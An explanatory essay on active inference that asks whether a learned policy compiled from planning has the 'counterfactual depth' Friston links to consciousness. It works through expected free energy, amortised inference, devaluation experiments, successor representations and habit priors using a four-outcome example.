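# Does a learned habit have counterfactual depth? Compiled policies, explicit planning and consciousness

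## Counterfactual depth and the problem of the learned policy

Counterfactual depth is a term from active inference, a mathematical framework in neuroscience that treats perception, learning and action as forms of statistical inference. It is the number of alternative futures, each conditional on something the agent could do, that the agent's model or its inference covers. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London and the framework's chief architect, proposed in *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018) that this feature of planning models separates conscious systems from the rest. Several colleagues have since taken up versions of the idea.

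Behaviour that once needed planning but no longer does is hard to classify under the criterion of counterfactual depth. An agent that meets the same problem many times can learn a policy, a mapping from the present situation to an action, that produces the planner's answer without planning. The policy evaluates no alternatives as it acts, but all its choices may still depend on alternatives that were evaluated earlier. Whether it has counterfactual depth depends on what depth is a property of, which the literature has not settled.

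### Active inference, plans and expected free energy

An active inference agent has a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world and the agent's own actions produce what it observes. The states are hidden because the agent can only infer them from its observations. For example, someone who hears tapping at a window at night cannot see the cause, but knows roughly how rain and branches sound and how likely each is in this weather. They can combine this knowledge with the sound they hear to form a belief about the cause. "Belief" here means a probability distribution and does not imply a conscious opinion.

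On this account, perception adjusts beliefs to lower variational free energy. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, write it as complexity minus accuracy. Free energy is therefore higher when a belief predicts the observations poorly or moves far from what the agent believed beforehand. It is never smaller than the agent's surprise, the negative log probability of the observations under its model, so lowering free energy lowers the upper limit on surprise.

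Simple actions fit the same scheme. A reflex starts from a fixed expectation, such as a normal body temperature, and acts until the observations agree with it. Choosing between courses of action is different because their results have not come in yet, so there is nothing to compare the predictions with. Whyte and colleagues distinguish planning from reflex on this basis, because planning requires "some form of counterfactual computation over future observations". When planning, the agent has to rely on prior beliefs about what sort of future it will bring about. In *The phantastic organ*, a review of predictive processing in the brain, expected free energy uses these beliefs to score how implausible each alternative future is for the kind of creature the agent takes itself to be.

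Active inference papers use "policy" to mean a sequence of actions over time. *Synthetic Spatial Foraging With Active Inference in a Geocaching Task*, for instance, describes policies as "sequences of actions or plans". In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, a policy is a mapping from the present situation to an action. The problem of the learned policy depends on this difference, so here *plan* means a sequence of actions and *policy* means only the mapping.

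*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) contrasts learning a mapping from states to actions, based on the value of states, with planning, based on a score for the agent's beliefs about states. Suppose two travellers stand at the same junction, one knowing the way and the other lost. A mapping from states to actions sends both in the same direction, whereas a planner that scores beliefs can send the lost one to look at a signpost first.

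The score for a plan π, in the form given in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, is

$$G(\pi)=\sum_{\tau}\Big(\underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(o_\tau\mid\pi)\,\|\,P(o_\tau)\big]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s_\tau\mid\pi)}\,H\big[P(o_\tau\mid s_\tau)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}\Big)$$

The sum runs over the future moments τ the plan spans. In the risk term, Q(o|π) is the distribution of observations the agent predicts if it follows the plan, and P(o) is the distribution it prefers. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero when they coincide. Risk is therefore low when the agent expects the plan to produce the observations it prefers. In the ambiguity term, H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the expectation averages it over the hidden states s the plan would pass through. Ambiguity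 is low when the agent could tell from its observations what state it was in, which is why turning on the light in a dark room improves a plan. A lower total is better. When the agent is still learning the parameters of its model, Whyte and colleagues subtract a further term, novelty, which is larger for plans that would teach the agent more about those parameters.

Active inference deliberately uses P(o), which looks like a prediction, to represent the agent's preferences. The agent assumes that it will end up where it prefers to be and infers which course of action would most probably have got it there.

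### A choice with four outcomes

For example, an agent makes two choices in a row, going left or right each time. Left then left leads to outcome A, which is worth 2 to the agent. Left then right leads to B, worth 5; right then left leads to C, worth 4; and right then right leads to D, worth 1. Each path leads to its outcome with certainty, and the agent can see exactly where it has arrived.

That certainty removes the ambiguity term, and risk reduces to the negative log of the outcome's probability under the agent's preferences. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* equates value with the log probability of a preferred outcome, a rule that can be used to turn worth into preference. B is worth one more than C, so the agent prefers it by a factor of about 2.7. The planner then has these scores.

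| Plan | Outcome | Worth | Expected free energy | Probability of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | A | 2 | 3.36 | 3.5% |
| left, right | B | 5 | 0.36 | 69.6% |
| right, left | C | 4 | 1.36 | 25.6% |
| right, right | D | 1 | 4.36 | 1.3% |

The last column comes from a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and gives the lowest expected free energy the largest share. *Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference* includes a factor that multiplies the scores before this conversion. The agent chooses B about 70% of the time with a factor of 1, and more than 99% of the time with a factor of 5. For simplicity, the planner here always takes the plan with the best score, so it goes left, then right.

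In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, the agent first forms beliefs about the states it would pass through under each plan, then uses those beliefs to score the plans, and only then selects an action. The calculation includes all four paths, even the three the agent will never take. The agent needs to consider them all because going left can lead to either the best outcome or one of the poorer ones, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to prefer one first move over another.

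### Viruses, vegans and "my future"

Friston's argument from planning to consciousness starts with a very permissive notion of inference. Any system that keeps returning to a limited set of characteristic states must, on average, act in ways that keep surprise low, and any system that does this can be described as inferring the causes of what affects it. This description fits cells, viruses and even natural selection, which on Friston's reading tests phenotypes as a statistician tests models and keeps those with the most evidence. If consciousness is a process of inference, as he holds, this notion is too broad to pick out conscious systems. A virus carries out inference in this thin sense, but, he remarks, "it does not have the same qualities as a vegan".

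Friston argues that the virus lacks a model of the future. Because an action's consequences come after it, a system can infer them only if its model extends beyond the present. The model must also extend into the past, since the present has to lie somewhere within its span. Friston calls this extent temporal thickness. A system that has it can choose actions by the surprise it expects to follow from them, as well as holding down surprise in the present. This makes it seek information and avoid being "cold, hungry, or dead". Its behaviour then has a purpose, and Friston calls it an agent. The vegan is an agent in this sense, but the virus is not, however well it adapts. Natural selection isn't an agent either, since it selects among systems, whereas a planner chooses among possible futures within one system.

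An agent's counterfactual futures form a decision tree. Each possible action opens a branch, and each branch divides again at the next step, so the possible futures multiply the further ahead the agent looks. An agent can do only one thing at a time, so it has to select one course from competing hypotheses about what would happen. On this view, consciousness is "nothing more than inference about *my* future", with the emphasis on a future that depends on what I could do. Friston reserves "counterfactual" for what has not yet happened, whereas he takes the neuroscientist Anil Seth to use it for rival hypotheses about the present as well.

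Friston offers some clinical observations in favour of the proposal. A person who has lost consciousness responds, if at all, by reflex, and reflexes deal only with the here and now. Researchers studying patients with severely reduced consciousness have often asked them to imagine an activity such as playing tennis, which is simulated action. Both observations fit the proposal, but they fit equally well with other theories that connect consciousness with flexible control. Vivid dreamers are also unresponsive, which suggests that responsiveness is an uncertain guide to consciousness. The more doubtful step is conceptual. Friston finds it plausible to call agents with thick models conscious "because they have beliefs about what it is like to act", but a belief in his sense is a probability distribution over the results of acting. It takes a further argument to show that there is something it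 is like to be an agent with such beliefs. He presents the idea only as a proposal, and writes that the usefulness of distinguishing surprise from expected surprise "remains to be seen".

More recently, Friston has asked for more than depth. In the interview *If I Exist, I Have Adapted* (Friston and Sobrado, 2026), he insists that the free energy principle, the physical principle behind active inference, is not itself a theory of consciousness, but helps one ask what kind of generative model a subject would need. A subject has to model the consequences of its actions and select among possible actions. It also has to model itself as the one acting, and he thinks the need for subjective experience arises only among others like itself, where "I did that" has to compete with "you did that". On this view, looking ahead at alternatives is necessary for consciousness but may not be sufficient. The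 requirement to look ahead matters most for the learned policy, because a policy that fails it cannot be conscious even if it meets the others.

### How far ahead, and how many ways

Friston writes of "temporal thickness or counterfactual depth" as if the phrases were interchangeable. *Conscious active inference I* likewise attributes "temporal or counterfactual depth" to any agent whose model includes plans. The two tend to grow together because, as Friston points out, more outcomes are possible the further one looks into the future. But temporal depth is how far into the past and future the agent's model reaches, while counterfactual depth is how many alternative futures it covers that depend on the agent's own possible actions.

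The planner in the example has a temporal depth of two steps and a counterfactual depth of four. If it instead made a single choice among four doors, one for each outcome, its counterfactual depth would still be four but its temporal depth would fall to one. A system that predicts the tides ten years ahead but cannot affect them has great temporal depth and no counterfactual depth, because its forecast includes none of its own actions. Adding uncertainty about storms would give the forecast many branches, but the system would still have no counterfactual depth, because the branches would depend on the weather rather than on what the system does.

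A more ordinary case matters most for learned behaviour. Suppose an agent's model contains only one path, in which the agent goes left, then right, then finds B. The model extends two steps ahead and includes the agent's own actions, so in that sense it is about "my future", but it contains no alternatives. Friston claims that a temporally deep model necessarily has counterfactual depth. That holds for a model that branches into different possible actions, and this one does not. An agent can expect the result of what it is about to do without representing anything else it might have done.

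Some authors define temporal thickness in a way that excludes the tide forecaster. Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *‘Seeing the Dark’*, associate the degree of a system's consciousness with how far it can project its own course of action and its consequences. They distinguish this from the depth of perceptual inference, where higher levels of a model represent things that change more slowly. Friston, Rosch and colleagues (2017), in *Deep temporal models and active inference*, simulated reading with a hierarchical model of this kind, in which slower sequences contain faster ones. A reader can follow the structure of a sentence over many words, and so have a hierarchically deep model of it, without considering any alternative action. *Deep Hybrid Models* lists another sense, factorial depth, for models that break the world into independent factors such as an object's place and its kind. In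 active inference papers, then, "deep" does not always mean that the agent can look ahead at what it could do.

Most theories of consciousness in this family rely on the temporal and counterfactual senses of depth. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review that looks for common ground among theories treating the brain as a statistical reasoner, reports this of the accounts specific to active inference. It adds that these accounts are still preliminary and lack detail about mechanism and implementation. A planner and a learned policy differ in mechanism, so we would need that detail to judge them.

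### Why agents compile their plans

Looking at every alternative takes a lot of computation. With two options at each step, there are 4 paths at two steps, 8 at three, 1,024 at ten and more than a million at twenty. If scoring a path took a thousandth of a second, the planner in the example would finish in four thousandths of a second, a ten-step planner in about one second, and a twenty-step planner in a little over seventeen minutes. The number of paths also grows with the number of options, so three options over ten steps give 59,049 paths. Animals and many machines often have only a fraction of a second to act.

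An agent can trim the tree, for example by abandoning branches that begin badly, but it risks cutting off the best path along with the bad ones. If it faces the same choice repeatedly, it can instead keep the answer and discard the working. The result is a compiled policy, a policy trained to reproduce the choices that planning would make. The agent then does the computation for planning during learning, and only has to look up what to do at decision time, the interval between an observation and the action chosen in response to it. This saves the most computation where planning requires the most, since looking up the first move of a ten-step plan takes no longer than looking up the first move of a two-step plan.

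The second agent in the example has stored "left, then right", so it goes left at the start and right at the next junction. These two entries contain nothing about the path through the right-hand door or about A, C and D. They do not even record that B is worth 5, or that the purpose of the two moves is to reach B. The agent might have acquired them by copying the planner, or by planning for itself until the answer stopped changing. It may still have the model it planned with, unused, or it may have lost it.

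As long as the four outcomes and their values stay the same, an observer could not tell the two agents apart. Each goes left, then right, and arrives at B. The habit agent is quicker, but a fast enough planner would match its speed. Internally, the planner considers and rejects three other futures on its way to B, while the habit agent considers none.

Friston's wording can support either answer about whether the habit agent has counterfactual depth. In his account, depth belongs to a generative model, which an agent can keep without using. Yet he also describes the conscious system as one "that can simulate multiple futures", which could mean either that it is able to simulate them or that it actually does so. *Conscious active inference I* requires rapid simulation within a few hundred milliseconds, while Whyte and colleagues require only that a belief be able to inform a choice among alternatives.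 In a note, Friston distinguishes planning a sequence of actions from following a mapping from states to actions, and he thinks such a mapping describes the behaviour of *E. coli* and pigeons well enough. This distinction seems to count against the habit agent having depth. But the bacterium presumably never had a plan to compile, whereas the habit agent's two stored moves are the same ones that a comparison of all four futures selects. The planner has depth on any of these readings, but it is unclear whether the habit agent does.

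## Habits, amortised inference and rollouts told apart

The habit agent's two stored moves could pass for a reflex, since the agent goes left without considering anything else. They are also a habit in the everyday sense and a compiled policy by definition. Someone might suspect that the agent still simulates the alternatives, but too quickly to notice. These descriptions concern different facts about an agent, and more than one can fit it.

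A reflex is an unlearned response to a present stimulus, such as the narrowing of the pupil in bright light. A habit is a learned response that the situation triggers and that persists when its outcome loses its value, as when a person keeps eating crisps from a bowl after they have stopped wanting any. A mapping counts as a compiled policy if it was trained to match a planner, whatever its other properties. In a rollout, before acting, an agent simulates step by step what would follow from a candidate plan. In one rollout in the example, the agent stays at the start and simulates going through the right-hand door, turning left and reaching C, which is worth 4.

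Under these definitions, a compiled policy is not necessarily a habit. It is a habit if its choices stay the same when an outcome loses its value, and that depends on what the policy takes as input.

### Solving each case, or learning to answer them all

A compiled policy can match a planner with very little work because of amortised inference, which means learning a function that gives approximate answers in one pass instead of solving each case afresh. To amortise a cost is to spread it out, and here the cost is computation. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, starts from a problem that an agent has to solve many times with small variations:

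$$y^{\star}(x)=\arg\min_{y} f(y;x)$$

Here x is the case at hand, y is a candidate answer, and f is the answer's score, where lower is better. In perception, x might be the tapping at the window, y a belief about its cause, and f the variational free energy of that belief. In planning, x is the agent's situation, y is a plan, and f is expected free energy. Direct optimisation solves the problem again for every x, as the planner does when it scores its four plans and picks the best.

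Amortised optimisation instead fits a function ŷ, usually a neural network, whose parameters φ are the same for every case:

$$\phi^{\star}=\arg\min_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\big[f(\hat y_{\phi}(x);x)\big]$$

The average is taken over p(x), the distribution of training cases. The search is now over parameters rather than answers. If a planner has already solved the training cases, the agent can instead learn by copying, minimising the average squared distance between its answers and the planner's. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions has no solved cases to copy, so its learning is closer to the first formula.

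Amos calls a model fully amortised if it has no access to the objective f after training, and semi-amortised if it still uses f, typically to improve a first guess over several steps. A habit agent that looked up "left" and then ran a rollout to check it would be semi-amortised. In one of Amos's examples of full amortisation, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 inference problems in 0.4 milliseconds, whereas solving them from scratch to the same quality takes about 8 seconds.

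The idea is older than its name. Amos notes that researchers often trace it to the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 1995. Its generative connections run from hidden causes to data, and its recognition connections run the other way to estimate the causes quickly. The wake-sleep procedure trains each set using the other. In the wake phase, the recognition connections infer causes from real data, and the generative connections learn to reproduce the data from those causes. In the sleep phase, the generative connections produce data, and the recognition connections learn to recover its causes. After training, the network can interpret a pattern without checking the exponentially many ways causes could have produced it.

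Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, used the word "amortized" for doing computation in advance so that later answers come quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, applied the idea to human reasoning. People meet many closely related questions, and reusing earlier work on them saves effort. When people answer two questions in a row about a natural scene, the first question influences the answer to the second only if the two are related, which is a sign of this reuse.

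### The amortisation gap

One set of parameters has to serve every case, so it may serve some of them badly. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated this error from another one. Let q be the belief that the network produces for an observation x, and q* the best belief of the same mathematical form for that x alone. Then

$$\log p(x)-\mathcal{L}[q]=\underbrace{\log p(x)-\mathcal{L}[q^{*}]}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^{*}]-\mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortisation gap}}$$

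L is negative free energy and log p(x) is negative surprise, so the left-hand side is the amount by which free energy exceeds surprise. The approximation gap arises because even the best-fitting belief of the allowed form, such as a bell curve, may not match the true posterior. The amortisation gap is the further loss from using a shared function to set the belief instead of fitting it to each case.

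Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders, networks that learn to encode images as a few hidden variables and to reconstruct them. To find q*, they optimised the belief separately for each image in a sample. With the simplest form of belief, the amortisation gap was 1.34 nats (units of natural logarithm) on handwritten digits, 4.22 on pictures of clothing and 37.47 on small photographs. The approximation gaps were 1.43, 3.06 and 14.75. Enlarging the encoder, the part of the network that produces the beliefs, cut the amortisation gap to 1.11 on digits and 3.09 on clothing. These networks are old and the sample of photographs contained only 100 images, so the sizes matter less than the pattern, in which the loss from sharing one function grew as the images became harder and shrank when the function was larger.

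In the doctoral thesis *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), Beren Millidge points out that amortised estimates tend to be worse than those from iterative inference, which refines an answer for each case. But the size of the gap depends on the case. For the habit agent it is zero as long as the outcomes keep their values, because planning could not improve on "left, then right".

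### Amortised action

The same choice between solving and learning arises for actions. In control as inference, an approach related to active inference, the agent assumes that its behaviour is optimal and infers which actions would make that most probable. The probability that a path is optimal rises exponentially with its reward, much as active inference assigns higher probability to preferred outcomes. *Control as Hybrid Inference* (2020) distinguishes iterative from amortised methods for this inference.

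*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) combines the distinction between iterative and amortised inference with the one between plans and policies. The resulting grid covers most of the standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

| | Solved for each situation | Learned once for all situations |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole plan** | Planning algorithms | Fixed action patterns |
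| **Policy** | Some methods from control theory | Standard model-free reinforcement learning |

Model-free reinforcement learning learns values or actions from reward, without a model of what leads to what. Millidge and colleagues found the top right cell empty among the classic algorithms they surveyed. An algorithm there would map a situation to an entire sequence of actions, which they compare to the fixed action patterns of animal behaviour. A stored sequence and a policy lead to different behaviour when something goes wrong. Suppose the agent sets off to the left but a gust of wind blows it through the right-hand door. An agent that had stored the whole sequence would still turn right next and reach D, which is worth 1. A policy with an entry for that junction would turn left and reach C, worth 4. The habit agent would have no entry for that junction, because its two entries cover only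 the junctions on its own path.

In a later essay, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge argues that a direct optimiser with enough computation can do things unlike anything it has done before. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a very large amount of computing power, whereas an amortised player would have to train on millions of games. In a new situation, an amortised agent generalises from the solutions in its training data. More computation helps it model those solutions better but doesn't take it far beyond them. One commenter replied that this depends on how the designers use the extra computation, because they could generate more training cases, including the strange ones that a search would have found.

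Another commenter gave an example from language models. To get an answer that a scoring model rates highly, one can generate many answers and keep the best, which takes a lot of computation every time. Or one can train the language model towards highly rated answers and then generate only one. The first method is direct and the second amortised, although both use the same scoring model.

### Whether a single pass can search

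Millidge raises a difficulty for his own distinction between direct and amortised optimisation. For some problems, a network may produce the best answers by solving them directly, so training that looks like amortisation could put a direct optimiser inside the network. He thinks this is unlikely to yield anything powerful in current architectures, because search seems to need iteration and branching, and a feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, with no loops or support for branching. But he allows that language models may run something like an iterative algorithm internally when they learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input.

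One commenter thought this too confident, arguing that nobody knows what a direct optimiser requires and that the space of feed-forward networks is rich enough that some of them may well be direct optimisers. They added that language models imitate goal-directed people rather well, which suggests something close to search in a single pass. Another commenter disagreed with that inference, since training on such a scale could also produce rules of thumb that look goal-directed without any search.

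The objection is right about small problems. A network that receives the values of A, B, C and D can find the better of A and B and the better of C and D in one layer, then compare the two winners in the next. These three comparisons take account of every outcome without a loop. A full comparison over a tree of two-way choices twenty levels deep would need only twenty layers but more than a million comparisons, so a network of ordinary size would have to consider a selection of branches or use rules of thumb. Internal look-ahead, meaning computation inside a network's forward pass that represents and uses future steps, is therefore possible in principle. Good behaviour alone is weak evidence that a given network does it, as the second commenter pointed out. The term "amortised" therefore describes how a function came about and how an agent uses it, but does not specify what happens between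 input and output.

### The devaluation test

Psychologists had a way of sorting learned behaviour long before these computational distinctions. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then gave them an aversion to that food away from the lever. When the rats were returned to the lever and pressing no longer delivered food, they pressed less. They had not pressed for the food since acquiring the aversion, so the change had to come from what they already knew about the result of pressing. Adams found in 1982 that rats with much longer training went on pressing despite the aversion.

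In the devaluation test, researchers lower the value of an outcome and check whether the behaviour that leads to it changes without retraining. According to *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015), researchers call the behaviour goal-directed if it changes, and treat continued responding as the defining feature of a habit. Long practice, stress and a weaker link between action and outcome also make habits dominant in people.

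Withholding the outcome during the test matters because even the simplest learner adapts if it gets new experience. A model-free learner stores a value Q for each action a in each situation s, and adjusts it after every step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

Here r is the reward received, s′ the next situation and α the learning rate. After long training in the running example, going left at the start has a stored value of 5, but that number doesn't indicate that the reward came from B. If B becomes worthless, the value stays at 5 until the agent reaches B again and receives nothing. With a learning rate of one half, that first visit would cut the value of turning right at the second junction from 5 to 2.5, and the value of going left at the start would fall only on later trips.

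Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain contains both a model-free system like this one and a model-based system that predicts the outcomes of actions. On their account, the system with the less uncertain estimate controls behaviour. Early in training, the model-based system makes better use of limited experience. With practice the stored values become reliable, while looking ahead through many steps still adds errors, so control passes to the stored values. The proposal explains why overtrained rats keep pressing, but it assumes that model-free learning and habit are the same thing. Gillan and colleagues, Daw among them, set out to test that link in people.

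Their first experiment used 90 participants recruited online. On each trial, a participant paid one cent to choose between two images. Each image led to its own second image on 70% of trials and to the other's second image on the remaining 30%. The second image then paid a 25-cent coin with a probability that drifted between 25% and 75%. Model-free and model-based learners respond differently when a choice leads to the less likely second image and that image pays. A model-free learner repeats the choice because it was rewarded, while a model-based learner switches to the other choice, which usually leads to the image that just paid.

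Participants played two such games at once for 200 trials, one for gold coins and one for silver. The experimenters then announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, so more of those coins would earn nothing, and gave 20 more trials without showing the results. A goal-directed participant should have stopped paying to play for the worthless coins. The experimenters measured sensitivity to devaluation as the number of responses in the valued game minus the number in the devalued one. Scores clustered at 0, from participants who had not changed their behaviour at all, and at 10, the maximum, from those who had stopped playing for the worthless coins completely.

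People who had learned in a more model-based way were more likely to stop responding for worthless coins. Each standard deviation increase in the model-based index was associated with a sensitivity score about 1.3 points higher (p = 0.004), while the model-free index did not significantly predict sensitivity (p = 0.67). The people who kept responding had mostly understood that the coins were worthless. When participants had four seconds to collect coins from a display, they took an average of 5.4 valuable coins and 0.6 worthless ones, and their choices did not predict whether they would stop responding.

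Gillan and colleagues noticed that the border colour told participants which coin was at stake, so someone could have stopped playing for gold without using anything they had learned about the images. In a second experiment with 95 new participants, a single game led to both kinds of coin. The experimenters raised the chance of a coin at one second image to 90% for 50 trials, which drew about 72% of choices towards it, and then made that coin worthless. Model-based learning again predicted who would change their choices (p = 0.0002), and model-free learning did not (p = 0.70).

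This is good evidence that devaluation picks out a real difference in how people learn, since the result held in two designs. But the evidence is correlational, and neither experiment trained people long enough to show a goal-directed action turning into a habit. The failure of the model-free index leaves the other half of the proposal unsupported. Gillan and colleagues suggest that model-free learning may have nothing to do with forming habits, or that model-free and model-based learning are ends of one scale, which the model-based index measures better. They also note that people could fail a devaluation test because of either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control.

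### Storing where actions lead

To test the habit agent, suppose B's worth falls from 5 to 0 while everything else stays the same. The planner scores the four plans again, finds that "right, left" is now best, and collects the 4 at C. The habit agent looks up its two moves, goes left then right, and gets 0. Its amortisation gap rises from 0 to 4 in units of expected free energy, because in this example each unit of lost worth raises a plan's score by one. Telling the habit agent about the change would not help, because its policy has no input through which B's worth could affect its moves.

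An agent can also store part of the planner's work and leave the rest to be done when it acts. The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, stores where actions lead and keeps what the outcomes are worth separate. For each situation s and action a, it records M(s,a,o), how often the agent can expect to reach outcome o if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. The value of the action is then a sum over outcomes:

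$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{o}M(s,a,o)\,w(o)$$

where w(o) is the present worth of outcome o. At the start, a successor agent that has learned the best second move at each junction has stored "B" for going left and "C" for going right. Once B is worth 0, going left has a value of 0 and going right a value of 4. The agent goes right, turns left at the junction and reaches C. It passes the devaluation test by a multiplication, without simulating any steps.

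The stored part still reflects old choices. Suppose instead that B is still worth 5 and D rises from 1 to 6. The planner goes right twice and gets 6. The successor agent is used to turning left behind the right-hand door, so at the start it still counts only C on that side. It compares B's 5 with C's 4, goes left and gets 5. At the first choice it considers two outcomes, while the planner considers four.

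### The value-reading agent

A compiled policy can also take account of all four. The value-reading agent is a learned function that takes the agent's position and the current values of A, B, C and D and outputs a move. To train it, one would draw many sets of values, have the planner solve each, and fit the function to the planner's moves. The planner is not needed after training. When B falls to 0, the agent's input changes from (2, 5, 4, 1) to (2, 0, 4, 1), so it goes right at the start instead of left, then left at the next junction. If training included similar values, it reaches C without further learning or rollouts.

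Amos describes a working system with the same structure that finds the lowest-cost way to move mass from one arrangement to another, such as shipping goods from warehouses to shops. A network called Meta OT takes the two arrangements and the costs as inputs and predicts the solution, so changing the costs directly changes the prediction. A conventional solver then starts from that prediction, whereas the value-reading agent acts on its output without refining it.

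| Agent | What it stores | What it does when it chooses | Path once B is worth 0 | Worth obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | A model of all four paths | Scores every plan | right, left | 4 |
| Habit agent | Two moves | Looks up a move | left, right | 0 |
| Successor agent | Where each move usually leads | Weights the outcomes by their current worth | right, left | 4 |
| Value-reading agent | A function from position and current worth to a move | Evaluates the function once per move | right, left | 4 |

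Gillan and colleagues write that changing one's behaviour after devaluation "demonstrates that a representation of the expected consequences" is guiding choice. The value-reading agent meets that description in a thin sense, because its parameters must reflect which moves lead to which outcomes, or the new worth of B would not send it to the right. But it need not simulate going anywhere, and the test would class it with the planner. Some of the people who passed may have done something similar. In the first experiment, they could have used a small value-reading rule: see the colour of the border, recall what that coin is now worth, and respond or not. The second experiment removed the coloured border, but a person who had learned which image usually led to gold could still have applied such a rule to the images. A policy can also pass by other means, for example if it has an input that specifies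 which outcome to pursue.

Millidge's thesis describes an imperfect match between model-free learning and amortised inference, and between model-based learning and iterative inference. The value-reading agent is one exception, because it is amortised but responds to a change in an outcome's worth as a model-based learner would. Habits are compiled, whether the agent copied a planner or learned from reward, because training has fixed a response that planning would have selected while the outcome was still worth having. The value-reading agent's policy is also compiled, but it is not a habit, because it takes the current worth of the outcomes as an input and the habit agent's policy does not.

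## How an active inference agent turns plans into habits

An active inference agent has to plan when it meets a new problem. If it later behaves like the habit agent, which looks up "left, then right" and considers nothing else, it must be using something it kept from that planning to choose its actions. Active inference theorists have proposed several mechanisms for this. In some, the agent still compares every alternative future as it acts, and practice only changes how much weight each one gets. In others, the agent cuts the comparison short or skips it. Counterfactual depth at decision time can therefore shrink gradually, and an agent's behavior can look thoroughly habitual before the agent has lost any of that depth.

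### A prior for what the agent has done before

The softmax that turns a planner's scores into probabilities can also take account of past behaviour. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and learning*, make the probability of a plan π depend on three quantities:

$$Q(\pi)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\ln E(\pi)-F(\pi)-\gamma\,G(\pi)\big)$$

G is expected free energy, and γ multiplies the scores. F measures how poorly the plan has accounted for the observations so far, so a plan that does not fit them loses probability. E is the habit prior, the probability the plan has before the agent considers where it leads. The agent learns E by adding to the count of the plan it believes it followed at the end of each trial, which raises that plan's prior probability in the next trial.

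In *Active inference and learning*, the agent then acts on a weighted average of what its plans predict. In *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*, it adds up the probabilities of all the plans that include an action and samples an action from the totals. Under this second rule, going left first would get about 73% in the example with four outcomes, because the plans for A and B both begin by going left. The agent in the example still always takes the most probable plan.

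Suppose each of the four plans starts with a count of 1 and the agent then follows the plan "left, then right" 99 times. While B is worth 5, the habit prior does not change the agent's choice, because it favours the plan that already scores best. Then B's worth falls to 0.

| Plan | Outcome | Worth now | Count | Probability without the habit prior | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
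| left, left | A | 2 | 1 | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| left, right | B | 0 | 100 | 1.5% | 60.7% |
| right, left | C | 4 | 1 | 83.1% | 33.1% |
| right, right | D | 1 | 1 | 4.1% | 1.7% |

The agent goes left, then right, and gets nothing. It fails the devaluation test even though it has just scored all four futures using the correct value for each. Following the plan also adds one to its count, so the agent is slightly more likely to repeat it despite the failure.

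The amount of practice needed to reach this point depends on γ. When γ is 1, the count for "left, right" has to exceed about 55 times the count for "right, left", so 54 repetitions are enough. When γ is 5, it would take about 485 million repetitions. An observer who saw only the behaviour could not tell this agent from the habit agent.

### A mapping among the plans

Friston and colleagues number the agent's plans from one upwards. Each plan specifies an action for each moment, so two plans can prescribe different actions in the same state. The agent also has an option zero, which is not a plan and specifies the next state from the present state alone, whatever the time or context. This option is a policy in the reinforcement learning sense, and the agent treats it as one more hypothesis about how it is behaving.

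The agent learns this policy from its own planned behaviour, so nobody has to supply solved cases. After each trial it counts the transitions it made from one state to another, and with enough repetitions the counts become a mapping between states. It waits until the trial has ended because later observations may have settled which state it started in.

A mapping from states to actions is useful only if the agent knows what state it is in, so it cannot help the lost traveller at the junction. Friston and colleagues raise this objection against dynamic programming, a standard method that finds the best action in every state by working backwards from rewards. Their agent can form a habit in an ambiguous world because its planned behaviour already includes the step that removes the ambiguity.

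They show this in a simulated maze with a centre and three arms. Food is in either the left or the right arm, and a cue in the lower arm indicates which. The agent has two moves and cannot leave the left or right arm once it enters, so its best plan is to visit the cue and then go to the food. It has ten plans to choose from, plus option zero.

When the food's position changed at random between trials, the agent acquired a habit after about 16 trials. It went from the centre to the cue, then to the side the cue indicated. Dynamic programming recommended going straight to the food, which requires knowing where the food is. When the first observation revealed the food's position, the habit and the dynamic programming policy were the same. A learned habit can therefore work even if some states are ambiguous at first, as long as the agent has resolved the ambiguity by the time its choice depends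 on it.

Option zero, the habit, can win even though one of the ten plans often predicts exactly the same behaviour. Friston and colleagues explain that the habit accounts for the same observations with a simpler model. Under the plan "cue, then left", an agent that finds itself at the cue after one move might have come from the centre or already been there, because the plan's first action leads to the cue from either place. Under the habit, it almost certainly came from the centre. This more definite prediction gives the habit a lower variational free energy.

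### Persisting for different reasons

In a simulation of reversal learning, Friston and colleagues prevented the agent from forming habits. The food stayed in the left arm for 32 trials, then moved to the right arm for another 32. After about 16 trials, the agent was sure enough of the food's position to skip the cue. When the food moved, the agent went to the wrong arm four times before it started consulting the cue again. Later it went straight to the new position.

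Option zero played no part in those four errors, although they look like habit. The agent strongly believed that the food was on the left, and it needed several unrewarded trials to revise that belief. On each of the four trials it still compared its plans and chose well given what it believed. Perseveration, which means continuing a behaviour after it is no longer rewarded, is therefore poor evidence that an agent has stopped considering alternatives.

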